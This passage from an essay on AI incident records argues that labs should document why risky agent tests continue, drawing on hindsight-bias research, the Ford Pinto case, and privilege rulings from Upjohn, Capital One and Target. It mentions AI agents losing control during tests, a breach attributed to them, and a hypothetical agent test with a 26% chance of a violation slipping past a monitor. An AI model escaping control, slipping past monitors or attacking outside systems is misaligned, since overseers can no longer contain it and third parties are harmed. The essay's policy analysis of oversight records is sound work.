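After a disaster, other people judge that decision with knowledge the engineer lacked. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how this affects legal judgments in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They asked others, who knew that a flood had happened, whether the city had been negligent to go without it. About a quarter of the first group thought the precaution was worthwhile, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent.

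OpenAI has similarly said that its early signals are easier to read in hindsight. The most convincing support for that argument would be a note written on 27 June, before anyone knew what the agents would do next. The note would also protect the engineer by showing which facts were available and who else had agreed.

An engineer is unlikely to pay damages personally. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do at work, and California law requires them to cover employees' losses from doing their jobs. But an engineer may have to testify, and colleagues may remember the decision as the engineer's mistake. People who have seen this happen might avoid on-call work or stop writing candid messages.

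Without a record of why staff continued the test, the company also can't tell which problem to fix. It may train engineers to recognize alerts that they had already recognized. If the staff on duty in June had no written perimeter, the remedy is to link one to every alert. If they had one but feared spoiling an expensive evaluation, managers need to make clear that stopping is acceptable. If a senior person told them to continue, neither remedy would help.

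### The argument that records incriminate

A company's lawyer might reasonably object to keeping these written records, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand them and use them to prove what the company knew. In the invented K-7 test, for example, the reviewer objected to 600 runs because there was a roughly 26% chance that at least one violation would get past the monitor. If an agent then broke into a hospital, the hospital's lawyer would show the jury that figure and the name of the person who approved the test despite the objection.

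The Ford Pinto case supports the objection. In 1972 a Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger. A jury heard that Ford's crash tests had revealed problems with the fuel tank and that fixes would have cost a few dollars per car. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. A California appeals court upheld the smaller award in 1981, partly because the evidence showed that managers had known about the danger.

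California's complaint against OpenAI includes the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A laboratory with poorer monitoring would have found fewer incidents to report.

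The objection is strongest for a company that keeps careful records and then ignores them. An approver who overrules a reviewer without giving a reason creates strong evidence for a plaintiff, as does a company that promises a check after 200 runs and never does it.

For most other decisions, the lack of a written record probably hurts the company more than it helps. Avoiding paperwork does not hide the warning, because alerts, network logs, transcripts and chat messages survive, and employees can testify. In OpenAI's case, the May sighting and the June alert are already public, but the public record contains no reason for continuing, and a good reason would help the company. The K-7 record also shows that the approver relied on a sealed network, ordered an early check of the logs and later refused live internet access. A jury might still disagree with the approver, but would find it harder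 to call the decision reckless.

Withholding information can also create legal risk. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted letters, and tells the court that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. The state now cites the gaps in what it received as a reason for the court to intervene.

An honest record doesn't help a company that made a reckless decision, because it would prove the recklessness. Such a company may well be safer in court without a record, though everyone else is worse off. Legal self-interest is therefore not enough to make every laboratory keep records, which is an argument for requiring them by law.

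### What legal privilege can protect

Companies sometimes involve lawyers in the hope of keeping sensitive records confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. An employee may refuse to reveal what they told the company's lawyer about a test, but must still say whether the classifier was off if asked. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects documents prepared because of expected litigation.

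An authorization record would rarely qualify under either rule, because staff write it to run a test safely. Copying a lawyer on the approval does not make it legal advice.

Reports written after an incident have a better chance of being protected from disclosure in a lawsuit, but a company can still lose that protection, as Capital One did. In 2019 the bank discovered that a hacker had stolen data on about 100 million people in the United States. Its law firm arranged for the security company Mandiant to investigate and write a report, which the bank tried to withhold from customers suing it. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over.

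The bank had already hired Mandiant to respond to incidents before the breach, and the new agreement covered essentially the same work. The bank first paid for this work from a budget for business expenses, and it gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even if nobody had sued. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, but it shows that putting a lawyer's name on a routine investigation may not protect the report from disclosure.

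Target had more success protecting its documents after hackers stole its customers' payment data in 2013. It ran an ordinary investigation alongside a separate one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a federal court let it withhold most of the second investigation's documents. A laboratory could do the same by having engineers write an internal factual account while lawyers separately assess the company's liability. National Law Review notes that the October practices do not address privilege and advises companies to plan investigations with lawyers where appropriate.

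Sharing information with independent reviewers makes it harder to keep confidential. A company that gives an outside evaluator its lawyers' advice may lose privilege over that advice, and the FTC plans to ask METR, one such evaluator, for information. Companies should therefore give evaluators the original logs and authorization records, which were never privileged, and keep the legal analysis separate.

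Lawmakers could also protect some safety investigations directly. In aviation, US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident as evidence in lawsuits for damages but allows its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI incidents could let investigators write frankly about causes while leaving the original authorization records available to people an agent had harmed.
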